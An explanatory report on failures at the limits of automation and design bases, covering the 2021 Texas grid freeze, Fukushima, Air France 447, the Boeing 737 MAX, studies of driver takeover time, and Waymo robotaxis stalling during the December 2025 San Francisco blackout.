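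The gas supply and the power supply depended on each other. To keep the grid from collapsing, ERCOT ordered power cuts, and some of them hit gas facilities that fed the power stations. The cold still caused more failures directly than this loop did. Across the whole region, freezing accounted for 44.2% of generating failures and gas supply problems for 27.3%, and freezing also caused some of the gas problems.

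Shortly after one in the morning on 15 February, the grid was short of generation and its frequency was falling. Cutting off customers, which could not help in Spain, was the right response, and operators had time to do it. Relays would have disconnected another 17,000 MW of generators if the frequency had stayed below a set level for nine minutes, and it stayed there for a little over four. Without the cuts, ERCOT might have lost the entire grid.

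But the cuts left more than 4.5 million people without power, some for as long as four days, and at least 210 people died, mostly of causes connected with the outages, such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning. The cold both shut off people's heating and made them need it. Water systems failed too. The city of Denton lost its gas supply and had to cut power to its water pumping stations and nursing homes.

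Grid operators in neighbouring states also lost many generators but needed far fewer power cuts, because they could import power from the east, where the weather was milder. Their imports reached nearly 13,000 MW, while ERCOT, which has few links to other grids, could import little more than 1,000 MW. The eastern power stations were far enough away to be an independent backup, which another gas plant in Texas could not have been.

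### Choosing the design basis

The design basis is the range of conditions that engineers build a system to withstand. For a natural hazard, they usually collect past measurements, estimate the severity of an event that occurs on average once in 100 or 1,000 years, and add a margin. Choosing how rare an event to plan for is a judgement about cost. Names like "100-year flood" make the risk sound smaller than it is. Such a flood has a 1% chance of occurring in any year, so a plant that operates for 40 years has a 1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33% chance of experiencing at least one.

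Engineers at Fukushima had a short record of tsunamis to work from. They originally designed the plant for a tsunami of about 3.1 metres, the height that one from Chile had reached at a nearby port in 1960. TEPCO raised its estimate to 5.7 metres in 2002 and 6.1 metres in 2009. A 2008 trial calculation that assumed a great earthquake closer to the plant gave a height of up to 15.7 metres, but TEPCO doubted the assumption and asked for further study. According to ICSF's summary, the IAEA faulted the company for taking no interim measures and the regulator for not requiring any. The generators, battery rooms and switchgear had no protection against a flood from the sea.

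The criticism is fair even if the higher estimate was uncertain. Watertight doors or a spare set of switchgear on higher ground would have cost far less than a new sea wall and would have helped in any flood. But in its 1990 review of design guidelines, Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission had explicitly ruled out the need to consider a long loss of power, according to the Independent Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident, a civilian group. The IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, concluded that Japan was unprepared because it had considered its plants safe, as World Nuclear News reported in *Complacency contributed to Fukushima accident, says Amano* (2015).

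When a hazard slightly exceeds the design basis, damage may jump instead of growing gradually, which IGEDD calls a cliff-edge effect. At a chemical plant in Neratovice, north of Prague, the Elbe flood of August 2002 rose 1.3 metres above the 100-year level. The emptiest chlorine tanks floated off their supports and bent the walkways above, and the safety devices and valves on the full tanks tore away. About 80 tonnes of liquid chlorine and 10 tonnes of gas escaped.

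### How a design basis ages

A plant's design basis can become outdated even if the plant doesn't change. If a warmer climate doubles the yearly chance of what was a 100-year flood to 2%, the chance of at least one such flood in 40 years rises from 33% to 55%. Changes other than the weather can have the same effect. American power stations had come to rely more on gas, so frozen wells in 2021 stopped more of them than they would have in earlier decades.

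BARPI's records include a chemical site in the Moselle department of France whose final treatment station could handle 2,150 cubic metres of water an hour. During heavy rain in March 2022, the inflow reached 7,560 cubic metres an hour. The surplus went into an 11,000-cubic-metre storm basin that had been empty the day before. At the peak rate, the surplus of 5,410 cubic metres an hour would have filled the empty basin in about two hours, which gave the staff little time. The basin overflowed, and 6,904 cubic metres of polluted water ran into a stream.

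A design basis can also overstate what equipment can withstand. In the 2021 freeze, 81% of the frost-related failures happened above the lowest temperature the owners had said their units could withstand. The inquiry recommended that owners also account for wind and precipitation, since a pipe loses heat faster in a strong wind than in still air. The freeze was the fourth cold spell in ten years to endanger American grids. FERC and NERC had asked owners to prepare for winter after earlier ones, but 26 generating units in ERCOT's area still had no plan for it.

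IGEDD proposes that French rules replace the historical reference event with a "reasonably foreseeable" one, based on the climate expected over the installation's life. It also proposes that the most hazardous sites test how they would cope with an exceptional event beyond that level, however improbable, and that companies prepare to manage for two or three days without outside help. After Fukushima, France required such tests of its nuclear plants but not of its other industrial sites. These tests are sensible because they don't depend on a correct estimate of the worst case's probability, although someone still has to decide how severe a case to test.

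### How often natural hazards cause industrial accidents

OECD (2026) uses "Natech" for accidents in which a natural event hits a site that handles hazardous substances and may cause a release, fire or explosion. France keeps one of the best records of these accidents, though its figures also include incidents that did no harm. According to IGEDD's analysis, the yearly number in France tripled in about fifteen years, to roughly 10% of all reported industrial events.

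BARPI's *Inondations en France en 2024* (2025) attributes 64 events that year to rain and flooding, the most after 2018. Its *Inventaire des incidents et accidents technologiques survenus en 2025* (2026) lists 43 events linked to heat and 6 to forest fires in 2025, France's fourth-hottest year on record. Half of them were at waste-treatment sites. Most were fires, but there were also power cuts, two of which killed farm animals. The 49 events were about 3% of the 1,534 incidents and accidents that the Ministère de la Transition écologique (2026) counted that year.

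It is unclear how much of the long rise is real. Companies may be reporting more, as IGEDD acknowledges, and in 2025 the number of reported events of all kinds rose by almost 25% while officials were reminding companies of their duty to report. BARPI also counts an event as heat-related even if heat only made it worse. The French cases have caused almost no deaths and little damage outside the sites, so they provide little evidence about the chance of another Neratovice. Exposure is easier to measure. Michigan Public (2022) reported that the US Government Accountability Office had found more than 3,200 of over 10,000 hazardous chemical facilities in places at risk from flooding, storm surge, wildfire or rising seas.

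Hazards can also occur together or in sequence, and a design basis that considers one hazard at a time may miss these combinations. Eunews (2026) describes a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and three partner institutions that covered 1,349 floods between 1981 and 2020 and looked at combinations such as a drought or heatwave followed by a flood. For an industrial site, heat and drought together may be worse. IGEDD notes that heat can make sensors malfunction and that drought can leave a site without water for cooling or firefighting. In a hot, dry summer, a fire could therefore start unnoticed, and the crew could then have too little water to put it out.

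## Why is it hard for people to take over when automation gives up?

The last seconds of the Spanish blackout passed too quickly for anyone to intervene, but many other systems rely on a person to act when the automation reaches its limits. An autopilot that cannot continue hands the aircraft to its pilots, and the driver of a partly automated car must avoid whatever the sensors miss. Researchers call the moment when a person must resume control a takeover. The person may have only seconds to act, may not have operated the machine for hours, and often does not yet know what has gone wrong.

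### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Designers often automate because they consider operators unreliable. But designers make mistakes too, and they leave operators with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Automating the easier tasks also takes away the practice that prepared operators for the harder ones.

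Experienced plant operators change a setting with few actions, and the process moves smoothly to its new level, whereas under an inexperienced operator it swings back and forth around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching an automated plant may handle it like a beginner. Such an operator also struggles to tell whether an odd response comes from a fault or from their own clumsy control. Operators usually take over because something is wrong, which calls for more skill than ordinary operation.

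Knowledge fades in a similar way. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations would not have those skills.

An operator also has to know the plant's current state. People who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has to take over at once must decide with very little information, so they need longer to understand the problem but have less time to do it.

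Monitoring automation is also hard. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happened. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Automation can also hide a growing fault by correcting for it until it no longer can. And when a computer makes decisions faster than a person and uses more data, the person can't check each decision in time. People who approve a machine's proposals face the same difficulty.

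Bainbridge matched the remedy to the speed of the failure. If stopping is simple and cheap, the system should stop by itself. If the process can wait several minutes, an operator can work out what is happening. A failure that takes only seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and if none exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. For failures between these speeds, trained reactions can give operators more time, provided that they practise often on a realistic simulator. The most successful automation may therefore need the most spending on training, because its operators rarely have to intervene.

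In the paper, Bainbridge argues from other people's studies and reports no new measurements. The paper is also less gloomy about operators than its title suggests. Bainbridge thought people without time pressure could be impressive problem solvers, and *The ironies of human factors* (2025) goes further, calling human variability an indispensable asset without which few of the field's usual remedies would work. The difficulty is time pressure, and Bainbridge gave an aircraft in flight as one example of a system that nobody can simply switch off.

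### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Searchers recovered the flight recorders 23 months later, and France's accident investigation agency, the BEA, used them to reconstruct the flight in its *Final Report* (2012).

The aircraft was cruising at about 35,000 feet at night, near a band of storms. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots at the controls. Ice crystals then probably blocked the Pitot probes, the small tubes that measure airspeed. The computers received conflicting speeds, and the automation disconnected.

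| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust. One co-pilot took control and raised the nose. A stall warning sounded briefly twice |
| 2:10:16 | The other co-pilot said they had lost the speeds |
| 2:10:36 | The left-hand speed display recovered. The aircraft was at about 37,000 feet, still climbing, and had lost about 50 knots |
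| 2:10:51 | The stall warning began to sound continuously, for 54 seconds. The flying pilot set full thrust and kept raising the nose |
| 2:11:42 | The captain returned. The aircraft was at about 35,000 feet and falling at some 10,000 feet a minute |
| 2:14:28 | The aircraft hit the sea |

A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose. In normal operation the A330's computers prevent a pilot from stalling the aircraft, but this protection depends on reliable airspeed readings. When the computers rejected the readings, they switched to control rules without that protection. The pilot flying may not have realised that the aircraft could now stall.

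All three links were involved. Between machine and surroundings, ice blocked the probes, and the thin air at that height left only a small gap between the wing's normal angle and the angle at which it would stall.

The cockpit messages listed the consequences of the fault but not its cause. The computers had detected that the measured speeds disagreed, but the pilots received no message about this. The messages they did get changed quickly, and one gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which could suggest that flying too fast was the danger. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning. The flight director, a pair of bars on the display that guide the pilot's steering, disappeared and reappeared several times, and it was indicating a climb when the stall began.

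The stall warning became misleading. Below a measured speed of 60 knots, the computers treated the readings of the wing's angle as invalid and silenced the warning. So the warning stopped when the aircraft was deep in the stall, and started again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose and the readings became valid. At least twice he responded by raising the nose, which was the wrong action but stopped the warning.

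The surroundings also affected the pilots directly. Darkness and cloud made it harder to judge the aircraft's attitude. The aircraft was rolling in turbulence, ice crystals were rattling on the windscreen, and the flying pilot had been uneasy about the weather for some minutes. When the stall shook the aircraft, he may have mistaken the shaking for a sign of excessive speed.

The original fault was in the speed displays, none of which was wrong for more than about a minute. But in less than a minute the aircraft had left the range of conditions in which it could fly normally. By about 2:12, only a very determined crew with a good grasp of the situation might have recovered it. The captain, who had the least information, came back when the aircraft was already falling. His colleagues told him they had lost control. He would have needed to question them about what had happened, but there was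 no time.

Bainbridge's account of fading skill explains only part of this. The co-pilots had never trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude, so they lacked the skill in the first place. Months earlier, they had practised losing the speed displays in a simulator, but without the burst of messages they now faced. Their stall exercises were at low altitude, and they expected the warning and had prepared their response. The BEA pointed out that a trainee who knows the scenario cannot experience the surprise of a real failure.

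This crew's surprise and failure to apply the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed were common reactions. BEA examined earlier flights that had lost their speed readings in cruise and found that crews never applied the manoeuvre, and that almost all of those who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant. Those flights stayed close to their planned paths, so the airline, the manufacturer and the authorities believed that the procedure controlled the risk. The lasting nose-up input was uncommon, however, and BEA could not establish the reason for it.

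Aviation's safety model relied on pilots to steady the aircraft and then find the correct procedure. On Air France Flight 447, the crew's failure to steady the aircraft made it impossible to find the procedure. BEA called this a "common failure mode", much as one flood can disable two generators. Air France was already replacing its airspeed probes with another model, and had modified its first aircraft two days before the crash.

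### The Boeing 737 MAX

In the 737 MAX, the automation acted on a false reading instead of handing over control, and the pilots had to recognise this and stop it. Software called MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. On each flight, it used only one of the aircraft's two sensors for this angle. Faulty sensors led to the crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 on 29 October 2018, which killed 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 on 10 March 2019, which killed 157.

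Boeing's safety analysis relied on pilots to step in if MCAS activated wrongly. A US House committee reported in 2020 that the company, following federal guidance, had assumed pilots would react within four seconds. In one of Boeing's simulator sessions, years before the crashes, a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds and judged the outcome catastrophic. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's tests had reproduced the nose-down movement but not the sensor fault behind it, so the test pilots did not face the other alarms it would set off.

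In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the pilots' control columns shook to warn of a stall that was not happening, and other alerts indicated that speed and altitude readings disagreed. MCAS, the automated system that was pushing the nose down, also paused and restarted after each correction, unlike the continuous movement that pilots had learned to recognise as a runaway stabiliser. The Lion Air crew's manuals did not describe MCAS. The captain countered it more than 20 times, then gave the controls to the first officer, whose corrections were too weak.

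Boeing had issued instructions before the Ethiopian crew's flight. About 35 seconds after MCAS first acted, the crew switched off the electric trim, which MCAS used to move the tail surface. By then the aircraft was badly out of balance and flying very fast, and they could not turn the manual wheel to correct it. They restored power to the trim, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

The 4-second and 35-second figures do not measure quite the same thing, because Boeing's covered only the first corrective response, not the whole diagnosis. But a first correction could not end the danger when MCAS kept activating. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, had the same fault in the same aircraft, switched off the trim and reached their destination. The task was possible, but the analysis had assumed it would be quick and routine.

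### How long drivers need

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies of drivers taking over from automated cars, with 4,556 participants. In a typical experiment, a car drives itself, a request to take over or a hazard appears, and researchers measure how long the driver takes to steer, brake or press a button. The average takeover time across 520 experimental conditions was 2.72 seconds, and condition means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

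Comparisons within studies show what changes the time:

- Drivers holding a device such as a phone took 1.33 seconds longer on average.
- Drivers facing their second takeover were about a second faster than at their first.
- Drivers with a longer time budget, the time left before the car reaches an obstacle or a limit of its system, took 1.35 seconds longer. If people have more time, they use it to check mirrors and settle into position.

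The last result means a short takeover time is not a good target in itself. People may respond quickly because the situation is desperate, and several studies found fast but hazardous braking or steering when drivers had little time to take over.

An average also doesn't show how many drivers are slow, and the slow drivers matter most. Suppose that drivers take 3 seconds on average to respond, with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds and a lognormal distribution, which has the long tail of slow responses that experiments usually find. If the car gives them 5 seconds, about 9% will not respond in time. With 7 seconds the share is about 2%, or 20,000 late responses in every million takeovers, and with 10 seconds it is about 0.3%. Zhang and colleagues warn that their averages cannot predict crashes, which may come from extreme cases such as a driver who has fallen asleep.

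Giving drivers more warning is not a complete answer either. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, concludes that no fixed warning time suits every driver. Takeovers go better when the warning time exceeds what the driver needs, but worse when it is unnecessarily long, because drivers may take an early request for a false alarm. The review proposes that cars predict each driver's takeover time and add a buffer. This is sensible, but the car would have to predict well for precisely the unusual drivers who are likely to be slow.

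Nearly all this evidence comes from simulators. Only 5 of the 129 pooled studies used a real car. Drivers in a simulator know that they cannot be hurt, which may slow them down. But they are also in an experiment where something is likely to happen, often more than once, which speeds them up. Some averages leave out participants who never reacted. Liang and colleagues compare these results with 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, which took an average of only 1.14 seconds. Ordinary drivers may not be that fast, because companies testing automated cars employ drivers to intervene. No short experiment, in a simulator or on a road, can reproduce months of trouble-free driving before the first failure.

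The clock in these studies also stops at the first movement of the wheel or pedal. Understanding can come later, or not at all.

### Eyes on the object, hands on the wheel

In a Volvo Cars experiment on whether attention is enough to take over from automation, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed into an object while looking at it (Victor and Tivesten, *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, 2018).

In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021), each participant spent 30 minutes on a test track near Gothenburg in a car that seemed to drive itself, following another car at up to 70 km/h. A person in the back seat controlled the car to simulate almost perfect automation. The researchers had told participants to supervise the car and intervene when necessary, for example if there were objects in the lane. The car reminded participants if they looked away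 too long.

Then the car in front swerved out of the lane and revealed a stationary object, either a garbage bag or a balloon made to look like a car, about three seconds ahead. The object had already been visible for a few seconds as the cars came over a crest. The test car did not brake or give a warning.

Requiring 30 of the participants to keep their hands on the wheel made no difference to their responses. Some of the drivers who crashed did not put their hands on the wheel before the impact. Almost all the drivers who crashed (95%) said afterwards that they had expected the car to act. All of them reported high trust in the car, but they gave that rating after the event, which could have influenced their answer. Many other drivers who trusted the car avoided the crash.

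The result fits Leveson's idea of a process model better than it fits simple inattention. The drivers saw the object, but in their model of the situation the car was going to avoid it. Thirty minutes of watching the car drive well had influenced them more than the instructions had. In related test-track experiments, a more automated car asked drivers to take over before they met the same hazard, which made it clear that avoiding it was their job, and nobody crashed.

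Avoiding an accident also involves acting before a hazard becomes urgent. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* used a simulator to compare manual driving with supervising a car that steers and controls its own speed. Most drivers acted in advance when driving manually. When supervising, drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre later and came closer in time to a collision. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (2022) argues that drivers need time to regain awareness, which a sudden failure may not allow, and that judgements of their guilt should take this into account.

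### Better routine work, worse failures

The same trade-off appears outside cars. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens, Li and colleagues, 2014) pooled 18 experiments that compared different amounts of automation. With more automation, people did better at routine work and had a lighter workload, but they knew less about what was going on and did worse when the automation failed. The harm was most likely once the machine moved from supplying and analysing information to choosing what to do.

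The finding may not hold equally in every setting. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) did not find the pattern among nuclear plant operators in a full-scale simulator. Laboratory participants usually learn a task in a few hours, whereas professionals bring years of knowledge and work in teams. Expertise may therefore protect people for as long as they maintain it.

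### Do people lose the skill?

Pilots seem to lose some manual flying skills more than others. Casner, Geven, Recker and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Their control of the aircraft and scanning of the instruments remained largely sound. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without the usual map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. This agrees with Bainbridge's point about knowledge, and pilots need those abilities in a takeover like the one on Air France 447.

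*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) raises the question of whether using AI weakens doctors' skills. It compares colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after they introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

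A drop of 6 percentage points is large enough to matter to patients, but the study cannot show that the software caused it. The study did not assign patients at random, so the two groups may have differed. The centres were also doing many more colonoscopies in the later period, and hurried doctors may find less. Even if the effect is real, the study cannot show whether the doctors had lost an ability or had come to expect a prompt, as the Volvo drivers expected the car to brake. The remedy depends on which it was, since a changed expectation might reverse in a few days but a lost ability would need retraining.

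Survey evidence from air traffic controllers is weaker still. In an August 2026 article for allAfrica, the aviation lawyer Cindy Hendrikse described a survey of controllers in several countries that pointed to overreliance, fading manual skills and a heavier workload when automation failed. The article does not give the number of respondents, and a survey records what controllers believe about their skills, not how well they perform. The survey does point to a difficulty that experiments with lone drivers miss. Most of the controllers said they had developed workarounds because their automated systems did not work together, so the staff who would have to take over were already doing a job that differed from the written procedures.

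Airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand from time to time, and The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* recommends this practice as a lesson for other fields. Hand-flying in good weather maintains pilots' skill at controlling the aircraft, but it gives them little practice in working out which instrument is wrong, a task that the pilots in the 747 simulator found harder.

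## What happens when many machines call for human help at once?

The co-pilots of Air France 447 had to take over only the aircraft they were in. Robotaxi companies, which run driverless taxis, instead rely on a small remote team that helps whichever car needs it. The team can be small because cars rarely need help at the same time. On the evening of 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco caused the same problem for a large part of one company's fleet. Cars stopped in the road while they waited for an answer, and some blocked fire crews and an ambulance.

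### Remote assistance

The company was Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent, Alphabet. Its remote assistance staff answer questions from driverless vehicles but don't drive them. Waymo explained the arrangement in a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026). When a car's software meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a request to a common pool of agents, and a free agent with the right certificate picks it up. The agent might confirm a fact or suggest a path around an obstacle, and the software can use or reject the advice. The exchange usually takes seconds, and the agent may next help a car in another city. Nobody watches a particular car, and the software settles most of its questions before an answer arrives.

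In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). They worked in four centres, in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, and if one centre failed, the others would take over its requests. This arrangement gives less protection against a surge in requests, which reaches all four centres at once because they share one pool of work.

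The savings also come from the small team. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) compares a remote centre with a safety driver in every car, who is idle most of the time, and finds the remote centre substantially more efficient. The remote centre removes slack, because fewer people are waiting for something to happen.

### The evening of 20 December

Some traffic signals went dark as early as noon. At 2:18 p.m. the fire department sent a crew to a burning electricity substation, and the fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city. Police directed traffic at some junctions, and officials advised people to stay at home.

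Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes the software also requests confirmation from a remote agent before crossing, and the car waits for the reply. Waymo introduced this rule in its early days, out of caution, and it had worked in smaller outages. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage, according to Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later.

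Waymo (2026) reported to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger services, that its cars had no notable difficulty for the first few hours. At about 3 p.m. it began to call some of them back because its own premises had lost power. At about 5 p.m. requests for human help rose far above their usual level, replies slowed, and some cars waited at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and began to park its cars or return them to depots.

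Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area for at least part of the time. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the commission's definition of a stoppage, in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. That is roughly two stops for each car, though KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and a summary by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, both describe some 1,500 stalled cars. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to fetch the rest, 62 cars by the company's count in KQED's report. Not all the stops were at dark signals, and Waymo attributes some to traffic jams and other drivers' behaviour.

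The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026), whose members compete with robotaxis, responded that Waymo had left out the number of requests, the time agents took to reply and the length of the stops. The objection is fair whatever its motive, because the 96% would include both a car that drove on after three minutes and one that drove on after fifty. The alliance added that a stop of less than two minutes can hold up a lot of traffic when the signals are out.

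### What the city recorded

San Francisco's transport agency replied to the same commission on behalf of the city's emergency, fire and police departments. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that between roughly 3 and 8 p.m. the city's 911 dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services. The calls lasted 2 hours and 36 minutes in all, most of it on hold, and one dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes. Fire department records contain three cases in which Waymo cars got in the way:

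- At the burning substation, a car blocked the road, and firefighters had to move it before more crews could get in.
- An ambulance left at 5:14 p.m. and met a disabled car on the way. Staff called the hotline at 5:28, and at 5:55 they called again to find out when Waymo's field team would come. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
- At a fire off Grant Avenue, a car blocked the street in front of a second crew. The city had sent two messages telling robotaxi companies to avoid the area. A dispatcher who called Waymo was still on hold 21 minutes after the first message.

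At 5:46 p.m., Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive about the car on Grant Avenue, and he kept sending locations for three hours, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

City staff identified 42 separate reports of trouble with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven were about stationary Waymo cars blocking buses or trams, in one case for 41 minutes. Waymo stopped taking passengers, but this did not clear the cars already standing in the road, and reports peaked afterwards, between 6 and 8 p.m.

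The city warned against reading too much into these numbers. Calls to 911 were about 40% above average that day, and the large majority had nothing to do with driverless cars. Staff keep records to run services, not to evaluate robotaxis, and it is hard to separate the effects of the stranded cars from those of the blackout. The city also believes the 42 reports are an undercount, because busy staff put their duties before paperwork. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved by hand, while the city had records of at least four such incidents.

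The ambulance delay is stronger evidence than the totals because its cause and time were logged, but the filing does not record whether it harmed a patient. Waymo reports 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 127 million miles, but crash statistics would not include a patient delayed by a parked car.

### The arithmetic of the queue

A small increase in how often cars need help can turn a short wait into a very long one. The figures below are illustrative because Waymo has not published the real ones.

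Suppose cars cross dark signals 30 times a minute and 10% of crossings produce a request for help. Three requests then arrive each minute. Twelve assistants who each take 3 minutes per request can clear four a minute, so they keep up. If the share rises to 20%, six requests arrive each minute and the queue grows by two a minute. After an hour, 120 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait 120 ÷ 4 = 30 minutes, even though each request still takes 3 minutes to handle.

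The queue also lasts longer than the surge. If the share drops back to 10% after that hour, the assistants can handle only one more request a minute than they receive, so the backlog takes another two hours to clear.

Call centres plan their staffing with a formula called Erlang C, which Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, applies to remote operators. Let N be the number of assistants and A the load, the average number of requests that arrive in the time one assistant needs to handle one. The probability that a car has to wait is then:

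P(wait) = W ÷ (1 + A + A²/2! + … + Aᴺ⁻¹/(N−1)! + W), where W = (Aᴺ/N!) × N/(N − A)

If three requests arrive each minute and each takes 3 minutes to handle, A is 9. With 12 assistants, 27% of cars have to wait. Dividing this probability by the spare capacity of one request a minute gives an average wait of about 16 seconds across all cars.

| Share of crossings that produce a request | Requests a minute | Result with 12 assistants |
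|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | Average wait of 16 seconds |
| 12% | 3.6 | Average wait of 1.6 minutes |
| 20% | 6 | No stable average; 120 cars waiting after an hour |

Going from 10% to 12% makes the average wait six times as long. Above 13.3%, requests arrive faster than the assistants can clear them, and the queue grows until the surge ends.

### Why average demand is the wrong basis

In the example, a day with one hour at six requests a minute and 23 hours at three averages 3.125 a minute. The assistants can clear 4 a minute, so a manager who looked only at the daily average would see no shortage. Waymo's method is more careful because it forecasts requests by city, time of day and expected mileage, but a forecast based on ordinary Saturdays does not account for a blackout.

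Erlang C has a related weakness, because it assumes that requests arrive independently of each other. Daw and colleagues studied requests that arrive in batches, as when a system sends one car's question to several assistants at once. They noted that disasters also produce batches. Suppose that requests still average three a minute but come in groups of ten. If there were always enough assistants, an average of nine would be busy, as before, but the standard deviation, the typical swing around that average, would be about seven instead of three. A company that wanted to cover the average plus two standard deviations would need 23 assistants instead of 15 for the same number of requests a day.

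Goodall considered an extreme case in which every car in the United States drives itself and needs five minutes of help once every 397 hours. Under those assumptions, 19,072 remote operators working in shifts could support the whole country. About 147,000 cars are on the road in Boston at any moment. If they all needed help at once, Boston alone would require more than seven times as many operators as the 19,072 for the whole country.

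Nobody would pay for enough staff to handle so many calls at once. Staffing therefore depends on cars needing help at different times, just as a backup system with two generators depends on them failing independently. A blackout breaks the staffing assumption because it makes many cars need help together, much as a shared cause can disable both generators.

### How stopped cars lengthen the queue

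The example leaves out the surrounding traffic. A car waiting at a junction holds up the vehicles behind it, which may include other robotaxis. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted that pictures from the blackout showed some of Waymo's cars blocking others. To clear such a jam, staff may have to free one car before another can move, which is difficult if the system handles each car separately. A photograph in the taxi drivers' filing shows at least ten Waymo cars in line on Broadway, approaching a junction with a stop sign and no traffic light, so a dark signal there cannot have stopped them.

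Congestion can also slow the assistants down, because a crowded junction takes longer to judge. If each request takes 4 minutes instead of 3, the twelve assistants clear only three a minute. The backlog of 120 cars then never shrinks, even after requests return to their normal rate. This is self-reinforcing feedback, as in the Spanish grid. According to Waymo's filing, waiting cars added to the congestion, and congestion caused some of the stops. No published figure measures how strong this feedback was.

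Before Waymo had explained the jams, Smith also suggested that poor sorting of requests could cause worse delays than a staff shortage alone. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Fortune, that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the episode an "operational management failure" and thought Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as its cars had trouble. The timing supports this criticism. The first signals were dark five hours before the surge, and the ambulance crew had been waiting for at least 27 minutes by the time Waymo suspended the service. But the software also contributed, because its confirmation rule determined how many requests a blackout would produce, and Waymo had written the rule for a much smaller fleet.

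### The changes at Waymo and the 30-second rule

Waymo staff can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars there more context so that they send fewer requests about dark signals. An alert now warns the company when such requests suddenly increase. Waymo also told city supervisors that it had set up a way to rank problems by urgency and had given its hotline staff more training. In the example, cutting the share of crossings that produce a request from 20% to 10% helps as much as hiring twelve more assistants, but cars then cross more dark junctions without a person's check.

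At a hearing on 2 March 2026, a Waymo manager took "full responsibility for the communication gaps" but could not give the number of extra staff for surges. Supervisors objected to agents in the Philippines judging conditions in San Francisco. Waymo replied that the agents' location had made no difference on the night. The figures support this, since a signal takes about a quarter of a second to travel between a car and an agent abroad, which hardly matters beside a 53-minute wait. The supervisors had better reason to criticize the hotline. In June 2025, six months before the blackout, dispatchers made five calls and spent 38 minutes on the phone without getting an effective response until the mayor sent a text message.

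A California law passed in 2024 took effect on 1 July 2026. The law (text in FindLaw, 2025) requires a robotaxi company to staff a telephone line so that a person answers emergency officials within 30 seconds, and to give each car a voice link that reaches a person equally fast. That person must be able to immobilise the car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. Officials can also order robotaxis out of an area, and the company must pass the order to its fleet within two minutes. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced further rules, which require companies to report immobilised vehicles and allow the DMV to limit the size of a fleet or the weather in which it operates.

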